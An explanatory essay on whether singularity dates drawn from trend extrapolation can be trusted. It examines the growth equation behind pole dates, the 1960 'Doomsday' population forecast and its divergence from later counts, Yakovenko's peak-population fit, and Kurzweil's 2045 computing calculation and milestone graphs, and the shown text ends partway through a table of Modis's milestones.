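# Can a singularity date drawn from long-run trends be trusted?

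## How a trend is turned into a date

A singularity date is the year in which, if some long-run trend continues, growth becomes infinite or change becomes too fast for humans to follow. Forecasters have drawn such dates from estimates of world population, records of economic output, lists of turning points in evolution and technology, and, more recently, measurements of what AI systems can do. Two of the best known are 13 November 2026, which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (1960) from about two thousand years of population estimates, and 2045, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date for what he calls the Singularity.

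A forecaster collects past values of some quantity, picks a type of curve, fits it to those values, and extends it past the last one. Some curves rise to infinity at a definite time, which the forecaster can take as the date. Other curves have no such time, so the forecaster has to choose a level that matters and calculate when the curve crosses it.

### The pole and the technological singularity

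Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point at which a curve goes to infinity. Futurists use the same word for an event in history, so we will call the mathematical point the pole.

Futurists' use of the word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that von Neumann had said accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, which he called an intelligence explosion. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the event, and described it as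 a point where "our models must be discarded".

Good and Vinge both gave dates, but neither date is a pole, a point where a curve goes to infinity. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Kurzweil explicitly writes in the *Epilogue* of *The Singularity Is Near* that his Singularity "does not achieve infinite levels" of computation, memory or any other measurable attribute. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, and adds that "discussions of infinity are not relevant".

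Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. One is infinite progress in finite time, which he says few people, if any, find plausible.

The date of a pole is therefore not necessarily the date of a technological singularity. A pole in a population curve concerns the number of people, and the equation doesn't include machine intelligence. A machine cleverer than any human could also arrive while every measured trend is still changing slowly. Sandberg describes a model of this kind, in which machine ability rises in a straight line and at some point passes the human level. He also doubts that historical data on the rate of change can support or refute an intelligence explosion, since fitting such data assumes that the singularity grows out of a large-scale process already under way.

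Some forecasters read a pole as a sign of a coming change of regime. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts the pole at 2052, give or take ten years, and interprets it as a transition to new behaviour, which would be smoothed out in reality. Sandberg compares this to theories of gravity, where an infinity marks the limit of the theory's range. On this reading, the pole is the latest moment at which the fitted law could still hold. The change might come well before then, and the equation doesn't show whether it would bring machine intelligence, a levelling off or a collapse.

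### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. Logistic growth starts out almost exponential, but its percentage rate falls as the quantity approaches a ceiling, which gives an S-shaped curve. Biologists have fitted this curve reasonably well to fruit fly populations in milk bottles. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets bigger.

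Suppose four quantities start at 100 and at first grow by 3% a year. The logistic one has a ceiling of 1,000. The hyperbolic one's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 115 | 116 | 116 | 118 |
| 10 | 130 | 134 | 135 | 143 |
| 30 | 190 | 232 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 220 | 297 | 332 | no value |

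After five years the four numbers lie within 3% of one another, and a small measurement error would hide the difference. Kurzweil makes a similar point about two of these curves in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he says that an exponential looks like a straight line over a short period. An early logistic curve is just as easily mistaken for an exponential, because when the quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth of its starting value.

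The hyperbolic column is empty by year 40 because that curve goes to infinity in year 33. The other three curves have a finite value in every year.

An exponential yields a date only if the forecaster also chooses a threshold. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in about twenty years and a millionfold in about forty. A forecaster who thinks machines will transform the world at a thousand times today's level therefore gets a date about twenty years earlier than one who thinks it will take a million times, from the same data and curve. Kurzweil accepts that the exponential "looks the same everywhere", but claims that its effects become transformative somewhere along it. A forecaster who uses a hyperbola doesn't need a threshold, which is a good part of the hyperbola's appeal.

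Growth can also outrun every exponential without having a pole. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay on self-improving AI, gives the example of a quantity A that grows at a rate proportional to A times its logarithm. Its percentage growth rate rises forever, yet A stays finite at every date. A record of rising percentage growth is therefore not enough to establish that a pole exists, because only a particular kind of curve has one.

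### The growth equation and the time left

The curve behind most pole dates comes from one equation:

dN/dt = a N^(1+b)

The growth equation is dN/dt = a N^(1+b), where N is the size of the quantity, dN/dt is the speed at which it grows, and a is a positive constant that the forecaster estimates from the data. The number b is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by N gives the percentage growth rate, g = a N^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is the same at every size and growth is exponential. If b is negative, the growth rate falls as N increases. If b is positive, the growth rate rises with N and the equation has a pole, a finite date at which N becomes infinite.

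Von Foerster and colleagues reached this equation by reversing the logistic argument. In a crowded milk bottle, each additional fly makes life harder for the rest, so the growth rate falls as the population grows. They suggested that creatures that can communicate may instead form coalitions against their environment, and that a larger coalition may be more effective. The growth rate would then rise as the population grows.

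The solution takes three steps. First, instead of N, follow the quantity N^(−b), which shrinks as N grows. The growth equation implies that it shrinks at a constant speed, a × b per year. Second, anything positive that shrinks at a constant speed reaches zero at a definite time, and N^(−b) can only reach zero if N becomes infinite. Third, divide the present value of N^(−b) by the speed at which it shrinks. Writing T for the date of the pole, this gives

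N(t) = [a b (T − t)]^(−1/b)

and, because a N^b is simply the present growth rate g,

**time left to the pole = 1 / (b g)**

The date can therefore be calculated from two numbers, the quantity's current growth rate on the fitted curve and b, which measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. If the growth rate is 3% a year, the pole is about 33 years away with b = 1, 61 years away with b = 0.55, and 333 years away with b = 0.1.

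A forecaster can look up today's growth rate, at least approximately, but the feedback exponent, b, is harder to determine because it has to be inferred from how the growth rate changed as the quantity grew. Each time the quantity doubles, the growth rate multiplies by 2^b. With b = 1, the growth rate also doubles, which is hard to miss in a long record. With b = 0.1, it rises by only 7%, say from 3% to 3.2%, which is difficult to distinguish from no rise in a noisy record. If the rate doesn't rise at all, b = 0 and the curve is an exponential, which never reaches a pole. Within this family of curves, any positive b produces a date, and small errors in b move a distant date by centuries.

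The date also depends on the growth rate. With b = 1, lowering the rate from 3% to 2% a year moves the pole from 33 to 50 years away.

### Reading the date off a graph

When b = 1, the size N equals a constant divided by the time left, so N doubles whenever the time left halves. In the table below, the constant is 800.

| Years before the pole | Size N | 1/N | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
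| 800 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.125% |
| 400 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.25% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 8 | 0.125 | 1% |

Plotted against time, N curves upward ever more steeply, and nobody could judge by eye where it becomes vertical. The reciprocal, 1/N, is much easier to extend because its points lie on a straight line. It falls by 0.5 in the first 400 years and by 0.25 in the next 200, which is 0.00125 a year in both periods. At the last row 0.125 remains, so a forecaster who extends the line finds the pole, the point where it meets zero, 100 years later.

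If b is not 1, the same method works with N^(−b) in place of 1/N, but the forecaster has to choose a value for b before the points will fall on a straight line.

The table also shows how a quantity can double infinitely many times in a finite period. The first doubling takes 400 years, the second 200, the third 100, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take 800 years in total. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used the same arithmetic in a 1985 model of AI speeding up computer research. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is four years.

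Real processes have trouble doubling in ever shorter times. If the table described a human population, the eleventh doubling would take less than five months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. More generally, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, there is no pole if every turn of the feedback loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, however large the gain from each turn. Growth can still be faster than exponential while it lasts.

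### The four choices behind every date

None of the arithmetic above is in dispute. What a forecaster has to defend are the choices that go into it.

**The quantity** is whatever the forecaster decides to measure, such as people, dollars of output, years between major inventions, or hours of work that an AI model can complete. The unit can matter as much as the subject. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line when researchers rate them in Elo points, the standard chess score. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

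**The data points and the period** are the values the forecaster includes and the years at which the record begins and ends. Old values are usually the least certain, and they are the highest points on a reciprocal graph. Suppose a forecaster has only the first two rows of the table and puts the earliest size at 0.8 instead of the true 1. The line then falls more steeply and reaches zero 267 years after the second point instead of 400, so a 20% error in one estimate moves the date 133 years earlier. More points would reduce the effect of such an error, provided their errors were not all in the same direction.

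**The functional form** is the type of curve, such as exponential, logistic or hyperbolic. The analyst chooses it before fitting, and that choice determines whether the curve can have a pole. A pure hyperbola fitted to growing data always has one, so the data determine only its date, while an exponential never has one, even when a hyperbola would match the data better.

**Structural invariance** is the assumption that the relationships which produced the past data will hold unchanged up to the forecast date. Von Foerster and colleagues state this assumption in the subtitle of their article, where population approaches infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over two millennia. Kurzweil similarly says that before extending an exponential trend, one has to check that the technologies behind it will not saturate. The econometricians Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Macro-Economic Forecasting and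 Modelling*, describe extrapolation as a method that "relies on persistence". In their account, a forecast needs both a good fit to the past data and regularities in that data that are informative about the future.

The assumption behind a pole date cannot hold all the way to the pole, because no population or economy can become infinite. The date can still be a fair guide to when the trend must break, provided the assumption holds for most of the way. If the quantity in the table kept to its curve until it was a hundred times its last recorded size, it would leave the curve one year before the pole. With a limit of ten times that size, it would leave ten years before. The serious risk is that the relationships change much sooner, while the quantity is still of ordinary size.

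Economists call such a change a structural break. Suppose a café owner's lunch sales have risen by 2% a month for three years because the firm next door keeps hiring. She extends the trend line and, relying on it, leases a second room. Then the firm moves to another town. Her records were accurate and the line fitted them well, but her sales depended on the firm, and she could not have learned from the sales figures that it was leaving.

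## World population and the date of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published their date in November 1960, so it can be checked against more than sixty years of later population counts. Their formula matched the counts well for about the first thirty-five years. Its error then grew very quickly, and by 2023 it gave almost six times the actual population.

### The 1960 calculation

The three authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, several in general reference works such as the *Encyclopedia Americana* and the *World Almanac*. They dropped any estimate that looked like a copy of another, because counting the same guess twice would give it too much weight. According to a note in the article, they also left 1958 out of the calculations.

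The curve they fitted is the solution of the growth equation, which they wrote as

N = K / (T − t)^k

Here T is the date of the pole, t is the current date, and k is 1 divided by the feedback exponent b. They chose the three constants by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data.

| Constant | Best value | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| T, the pole | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 years |
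| K | 1.79 × 10^11 | ± 0.14 × 10^11 |
| k | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |

The estimates typically lay about 7% away from the curve. Because k is so close to 1, world population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026.

Von Foerster and colleagues expected feedback because, in terms of game theory, people who communicate well enough form a coalition that is in effect one player, with nature as the only opponent. They pointed to the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication as signs of this in humans, but measured neither. The fit tests only whether the growth rate rose with population, and other mechanisms would produce the same pattern, including the economist Michael Kremer's later theory that more people have more ideas.

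The feedback was also much stronger than they had supposed. They had tentatively assumed that the growth rate is a "weak function" of population, but the fitted k means that b is about 1.01, so the growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles. Smith and Moore, in a teaching module for mathematics students, ask readers to check this against the data.

For fun, the authors also ran the formula backwards. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is conceivable, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, although astronomers at the time of the paper thought the universe was about 24 billion years old. The authors accepted that the formula doesn't hold that far back, because its assumption about communication loses its meaning. They still concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations. They counted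 about 100 generations in two thousand years, so three generations would last until roughly 2020.

### How much of it was a joke

The choice of day was certainly a joke. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* converts 2026.87 into 13 November 2026 and calls the resulting title a public-relations masterpiece. That date is a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. The calculation had a margin of five and a half years on either side, so it could not identify the month or the day.

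Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population either. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he used the equation to show "in an attention-getting manner" that a population growing at an accelerating rate was heading for trouble. His own article contains many jokes, including the claim that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve because they will be squeezed to death.

The serious part was about birth control. The authors wanted a mechanism, which they named a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population constant. They calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 value, or an average of just over two children per family. One measure they listed was a heavy tax on families with more than two children.

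It is harder to tell how seriously the authors meant the year. The subtitle includes the condition "if it grows as it has grown", so a change in that pattern of growth doesn't contradict it. But later in the paper they wrote, without any condition, that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which a reader could fairly take as a forecast.

On 24 March 1961, *Science* printed comments by Robertson, Bond, Cronkite, Hutton, Howland and Shinbrot, together with an answer from von Foerster and colleagues. The exchange took up eleven pages, about twice the length of the original article. A further reply, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*, followed in 1962.

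Demographers distinguish a projection, which works out what would follow from stated assumptions, from a forecast, which claims that something will happen. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, projected that at the growth rate of the time, the world's 4 billion people would become about 15 billion by 2050. In the same paragraph, he reported that others thought the population had already reached its ceiling. By these definitions, the subtitle of the 1960 article is a projection and the sentence about ten years is a forecast. Calling the date a projection protects its authors from the charge of being wrong, but the date then gives no reason to expect anything in 2026 unless there are also grounds to think its assumptions will hold.

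### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

The table compares the formula, worked out for 1 January of each year, with rounded counts in billions.

| Year | Formula | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021) gives the counts for 1960 and 1974, and Parabola (2024) gives 6 billion for 1999 and 7 billion for 2011. The last figure is a World Bank number used in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). The entries for 2000 and 2020 are interpolations. If the population kept growing at its average rate since 2011, nearly 90 million a year, it would be about 8.3 billion in 2026. The formula gives 205 billion for 1 January 2026.

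For more than three decades, this comparison made the formula look impressive. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two such checks in *Science*: the mathematician James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). Population counts support Umpleby's title. *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) gives the date as 11 July 1987, when the formula gave 4.7 billion. *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (Cohen, 1992) cites a United Nations figure of 5.3 billion for 1990, which was still ahead of the formula.

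The population's lead over the formula disappeared in the mid-1990s. Moffett (1994) put the population at about 5.6 billion, roughly level with the formula. Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) gave 5.8 billion, compared with the formula's 6.2 billion for that year. The same article reported a study by the demographer Wolfgang Lutz, who expected that the world's population would probably never double again. Under the 1960 formula, it would have doubled in the next fifteen years.

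But the average annual growth rates between the same round counts show that the process behind the formula had changed long before the totals crossed.

| Period | Formula | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1974–1987 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 1987–1999 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 1999–2011 | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 2011–2023 | 12.3% | 1.2% |

A pole requires the growth rate to keep rising. The rate stopped rising in the 1960s, within about ten years of the article's publication, and has fallen in every later period of the table. The population stayed above the formula's prediction only because it had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s and early 1970s. By 1974 it was 14% above the prediction, and although growth then slowed, the prediction took roughly twenty years to catch up.

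A check of the total population in 1987 was accurate but misleading. The total reflects all past growth, so it responds slowly when the growth rate changes. The growth rate, which the feedback is supposed to drive, was already about a third below what the formula required by 1987. Some natural scientists had meanwhile kept using the old law. *Binary Population Growth Processes* (Fowler, 1983) still described human population increase as dependent on the square of the population, which is the growth equation with b = 1.

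In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms (2010) added the population counts since 1960 and found that the data no longer supported the model. He proposed S-shaped curves with five adjustable constants, which do not become infinite at any date. By 2010 there was good evidence for choosing such a curve, though the data available in 1960 would have given little reason to do so.

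### Why growth slowed

The world population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. Demographers call the modern change in these rates the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food supplies, sanitation and medicine improve, and growth speeds up because birth rates are still high. Later, birth rates fall too, and growth slows.

The coalition story explains the first half of this transition fairly well. Larger, better-connected societies produced better technology, fewer people died young, and the population grew faster. But a death rate can't fall below zero, so this part of the feedback had to end. Any further acceleration had to come from more births, and couples were starting to have fewer children because more of their children survived, more families lived in cities where children cost money instead of earning it, and contraception became easier to get.

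Von Foerster and colleagues had treated the population growth rate as a rough indicator of the standard of living. By the 1980s, however, populations were growing more slowly in richer countries than in poorer ones. *The day the world population reached five billion* projected that the populations of developing countries would grow three times as fast as those of developed ones, and described falling birth rates throughout Europe. Von Foerster and colleagues were mostly right to be confident that technology would keep feeding people, but they wrongly assumed that well-fed people would go on having as many children as before.

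The slowdown was easy to miss because young populations keep growing for decades after birth rates start to fall. Moffett explained in 1994 that the growth rate had dropped but the population was still growing, because so many people in poor countries were young and had yet to have children. Since 1974 the world has added a billion people about every twelve years, which is close to linear growth.

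Biology would eventually have stopped population from following the hyperbola. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so to reach the 12% annual growth that the formula predicted after 2011, each of them would have had to give birth about every two years, even if nobody died. Anyone could have calculated this limit in 1960, and if it had been the only one, the formula might have been a decent guide until around 2000. But the growth rate started falling when it was only about 2% a year, a rate that many individual countries had already exceeded, so something other than the biological limit slowed it.

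The actual outcome looks much like the peoplo-stat, though no one is in charge of it. Yakovenko quotes a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that global fertility will soon fall below the level needed to keep the population constant, and may already have. That level is slightly over two children per family, the average that the 1960 article called for.

### Charlemagne's forecast

The 1960 paper did offer evidence that its date was reliable. It applied the same equation to the population figures available to earlier rulers and reported that the date would have moved surprisingly little. The last column below shows the paper's stated error for each ruler, divided by the time then left before the predicted date.

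| Forecaster | Approximate year | Years left | Stated error | Error as share of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne | 800 | 1,227 | 300 years | 24% |
| Elizabeth I | 1600 | 427 | 110 years | 26% |
| Napoleon | 1800 | 227 | 30 years | 13% |
| The authors | 1960 | 67 | 10 years | 15% |

This is an early form of backtest, in which an analyst refits a model to data that end at an earlier date and checks what it would have predicted. The error falls from 300 years to 10, mostly because the later data end closer to the predicted date. On a hyperbola with k near 1, the time left is a constant divided by the population, so a 25% error in the population produces an error of about 25% in the time left. As a share of the time left, the errors for Charlemagne and Elizabeth are about equal, and the paper's own error is no smaller than Napoleon's.

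The backtest also used hindsight. It assumes Charlemagne had the hyperbola, a curve nobody would have picked in the year 800. The article says the check "requires only simple calculations" but doesn't print them, so it is unclear whether he is also assumed to have the values of K and k that the authors worked out from eleven more centuries of data. With those values, he would need only one population estimate to find the date.

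The date is much less stable in Yakovenko's newer analysis. He used reconstructed populations back to 10,000 BCE and added a constant to the growth rate, so that even a very small population grows a little. When fitted to the years before 1700, his curve has its pole in 3130. On that evidence, Elizabeth would have been wrong by about 1,100 years, rather than the 110 given in the 1960 article. The difference comes partly from the data and partly from the added constant, and both are reasonable choices.

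Even a flawless backtest would have shown only that the growth rate rose with population in much the same way from Charlemagne's time until 1960. All three imaginary forecasts covered periods in which that relationship continued, at least in the authors' data, so none of them could test what would happen when it stopped. Similarly, the printed margin of ± 5.50 years describes how far scatter in the estimates could move the pole if the formula is right. It leaves out the chance that the formula will stop applying, which turned out to matter far more than the scatter over the following decades.

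### Different poles from the same data

The date was less certain than the margin suggests, even among hyperbolic models. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Johansen and Sornette, puts the pole at 2052. Johansen and Sornette also fixed the pole in advance and let the exponent adjust, using population data up to 2000. Yakovenko reports the results.

| Pole fixed at | Best-fitting k | Growth rate in 1960 on that curve |
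|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.88 | 1.26% |
| 2040 | 1.01 | 1.26% |
| 2050 | 1.14 | 1.27% |

The last column follows from the formula for the time left, since the growth rate on such a curve is k divided by the number of years to the pole. Moving the pole ten years later lowers the growth rate, and a larger k raises it again. In 1960 the two changes nearly cancel, so three curves with poles twenty years apart were growing at almost the same rate. An analyst can tell them apart only by how their growth rates changed over previous centuries, which means relying on the oldest and least certain estimates.

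In Johansen and Sornette's fits, the exponent k rises by about 0.013 for each year added to the pole date. At that rate, a margin of 5.5 years in the date would correspond to a margin of about 0.07 in k, but von Foerster and colleagues reported 0.009. They used different data and did not explain how they calculated their margins, so this may not be an error, but it is a reason to doubt that the 1960 estimates determined the exponent so precisely.

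Yakovenko regards k = 0.88 and k = 1.14 as close enough to 1 to be consistent with a simple hyperbola, given the scatter in the data. That seems fair for the shape of the curve, but these small differences in k shift the singularity date by twenty years.

### A peak in 2030?

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, agrees that the hyperbola has ended but still thinks its pole is informative. He divides the record into separate regimes. Growth before 1700 follows the slow curve that leads to 3130. From around 1693, growth follows a much faster one, with its pole in 2030. If the earlier curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today, a tenth of the actual number.

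In Yakovenko's account, the population record contains two structural breaks, one upward and one downward. He attributes the first to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose almost linearly with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. This close match doesn't by itself establish whether fuel allowed the population to grow or a growing population burned more fuel. He thinks each drove the other.

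For the second break, he looks at the graph of 1 divided by the population. Until 2000 the points fall along a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. After that they bend away above it. He fits the bend with a formula that physicists use when two curves approach each other without crossing:

1/N = √[(T − t)² + τ²] / C

The constant τ has little effect far from the pole, where the formula is nearly an ordinary hyperbola. Near the pole, τ keeps 1/N above zero, so the population reaches a maximum at t = T. With τ at 32 years and a small correction for the earlier centuries, Yakovenko calculates that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

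The decline comes entirely from the choice of formula. Because (T − t) is squared, the curve is symmetric about its peak, so the population it gives for 2062 must equal the one it gives for 1998. Another physicist, Sergei Kapitza, had smoothed the same hyperbola differently, so that the population levels off and stays there. Yakovenko rejects that version because its yearly increase is largest at the pole, whereas the real one peaked decades before 2030. The objection is good, but his own curve has a similar problem. Although it follows the population totals closely, its percentage growth rate peaks in 1998, at about 1.6%, which is some thirty years too late. In the counts, the rate was about 2.1% a year between 1960 and 1974 and has fallen since.

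The year 2030 also depends on the formula used to round off the hyperbola. Yakovenko found that poles in 2040 and 2050 fit the data up to 2000 decently, but he ruled them out because his formula could not match the years after 2000 with either date. Someone using a different formula might have kept one of them.

The United Nations expects a much later peak. According to Yakovenko, the most probable scenario in its 2024 report puts the peak in the mid-2080s. The UN has been moving this date earlier, and he thinks it will continue to do so. Others also suspect the official date is too late. Resilience's *Peak Population Projections* (2024) used two simple curve fits, which its author called "embarrassingly crude", and got peaks in 2042 and 2033.

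Fertility has fallen so far that a peak some decades before the UN's date is quite possible, but a peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion is much harder to believe. The World Bank's count for 2023 was 8.06 billion, so the population could grow by only 24 million a year until 2030, compared with an average of nearly 90 million a year from 2011 to 2023. At close to the recent pace, it would pass Yakovenko's maximum by early 2026. The fall after the peak would require deaths to exceed births by an average of about 75 million a year for 32 years.

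Yakovenko argues that the turn should come this soon because a population's growth time, which is 1 divided by its growth rate, can't shrink much below a human lifetime. Growth time fell from thousands of years to decades as the hyperbola steepened, and the shortest on his curve is 64 years. But in the 1960s and early 1970s the actual growth time was about 48 years, so the population has already passed that supposed limit. Even a firm limit on the speed of growth would give no reason for the population to start shrinking.

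Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two later without altering his main findings. His *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* was still listing talks on the forecast in February 2026. A twenty-year delay would put the peak in 2050, which is a reasonable guess, but the pole in 2030 would then be very little evidence for it.

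## Kurzweil's 2045 and the choice of historical milestones

Kurzweil extended an exponential curve, which, unlike von Foerster's, does not reach infinity at a finite date, so he had to choose a level that would count as the Singularity. "I set the date," he writes in *THE SINGULARITY IS NEAR*, a set of questions and answers about his 2005 book. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

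Kurzweil calculated 2045 by extending a curve of computing's price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Many readers know him better for his graphs in which major turning points in evolution and technology come faster and faster. He uses those graphs to argue that change accelerates, but not to calculate the date.

### From the price of computing to a year

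AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's calculation from the book. Kurzweil puts a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and all living human brains together at 10^26. In the early 2030s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computers. One year's spending would therefore buy about 10^26 calculations per second, matching all living human brains combined.

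Kurzweil thinks that when a year's new computers first match all human brains, our intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough to count as the Singularity. He places it in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second and a year's new computers to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains. AI Impacts finds no reason for choosing that multiple. A billion might work as an upper bound, because something disruptive should have happened by then, but it is unclear why matching all of humanity every year wouldn't be disruptive enough.

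The 2045 date also depends on computing improving much faster than Kurzweil's stated rate. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings. If "the early 2030s" means 2032, thirteen years remain until 2045, and price-performance would have to double about every five months. In the questions and answers, Kurzweil says that information technologies double in power about every year, which makes a billionfold gain in thirty years. So 2045 requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, a pattern he calls double exponential growth.

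In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date and writes that "we have kept on schedule". He reports that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, and that computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied it by about 260,000.

The table starts from Kurzweil's figure for the early 2030s and shows when, at three rates of growth, the computers built in a single year would reach various multiples of all human intelligence.

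| Multiple of all human intelligence | Doubling every 5 months | Every 12 months | Every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 1,000 | 2036 | 2042 | 2045 |
| 1 million | 2041 | 2052 | 2059 |
| 1 billion | 2045 | 2062 | 2072 |

Higher spending on computers would bring these dates forward. At the slowest speed, each tenfold increase in spending would do so by about four years. The starting point is also uncertain, since Kurzweil expects in the questions and answers that $1,000 will buy a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030, a hundred times the figure in the reconstruction. If computing per dollar then doubled every year, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second in 2053.

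His newer figures do show some acceleration. He also reports that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959. Together, the two gains imply an average doubling time of about 20 months from 1959 to 2005 and 16 months since then, which is still much longer than five months.

The threshold has since dropped. In the 2024 book, the Singularity is the point at which people merge with AI and extend their minds "many millions-fold", which takes far less computing than the earlier threshold of a billion times all of humanity. Kurzweil's price-performance chart ends at a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 10^15 for $1,000, so machines in 2023 can't have done better than that. In 2005 he had expected 10^16 by 2020. If the sixteen-month doubling continues, $1,000 will buy a million brains' worth of computing in 2054 at the earliest. If a brain needs only 10^14 calculations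 per second, the bottom of his range, this could happen in 2045, so the old date may still be about right, but for the lower threshold.

All of this concerns hardware, and Kurzweil agrees that hardware isn't enough. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, because brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, and he forecast effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's reply that brain science moves irregularly and gets harder as scientists learn more. Allen was right to doubt this approach, but large language models, which engineers train on text without first understanding the brain, led other forecasters to predict dates closer to Kurzweil's. Kurzweil notes that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from the 2040s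 or 2050s to 2029, his own date for human-level AI.

### What the milestone graphs were for

Kurzweil's milestone graphs plot how long ago each turning point happened against the time that passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended that line, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and wrote that the graphs show only that there has been acceleration. The horizontal axis counts years before the present in tenfold steps (1,000, 100, 10, 1, 0.1), so the line never reaches today, however far it is extended, and the axis cannot show future dates.

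Kurzweil would accept extending the trend into the future if the time axis used ordinary calendar years. He makes such a forecast himself, saying that the rate of progress doubles every decade. As an illustration, he says that the progress of the whole twentieth century would have taken twenty years at the rate of 2000. The same amount of progress would next take fourteen years, and then only seven.

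In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess continues the sequence as 14, 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on, until a century's worth of change takes about eight hours. He rightly finds the result absurd. The intervals add up to 28 years, which gives a pole in 2028. But a rate of change that doubles every decade doesn't produce this sequence. At that rate, the first four centuries' worth of change take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals keep getting shorter, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no pole. Kurzweil's two rounded numbers, 14 and 7, fit either pattern, and Bess continued them as a hyperbola.

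### Twenty-eight turning points

Much of the data behind the graphs came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. In 2002 he set out to measure how change and complexity had grown since the Big Bang. Modis (2024) writes in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that he started from thirteen lists of major turning points. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the total as 302 events.

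He sorted the events by age into bins that get wider further back in time. He then averaged the dates in each cluster and treated it as one "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet combined with the sequencing of the human genome. Averaging made some of the dates strange. Theasteroid that killed the dinosaurs is dated to 55 million years ago, about ten million years too recent, and the start of agriculture to 19,200 years ago.

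To estimate amounts of change from dates, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, which makes the change each one introduced proportional to 1 divided by the time until the next.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next (years) | Change (1/gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
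| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 0.003 |
| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 0.008 |
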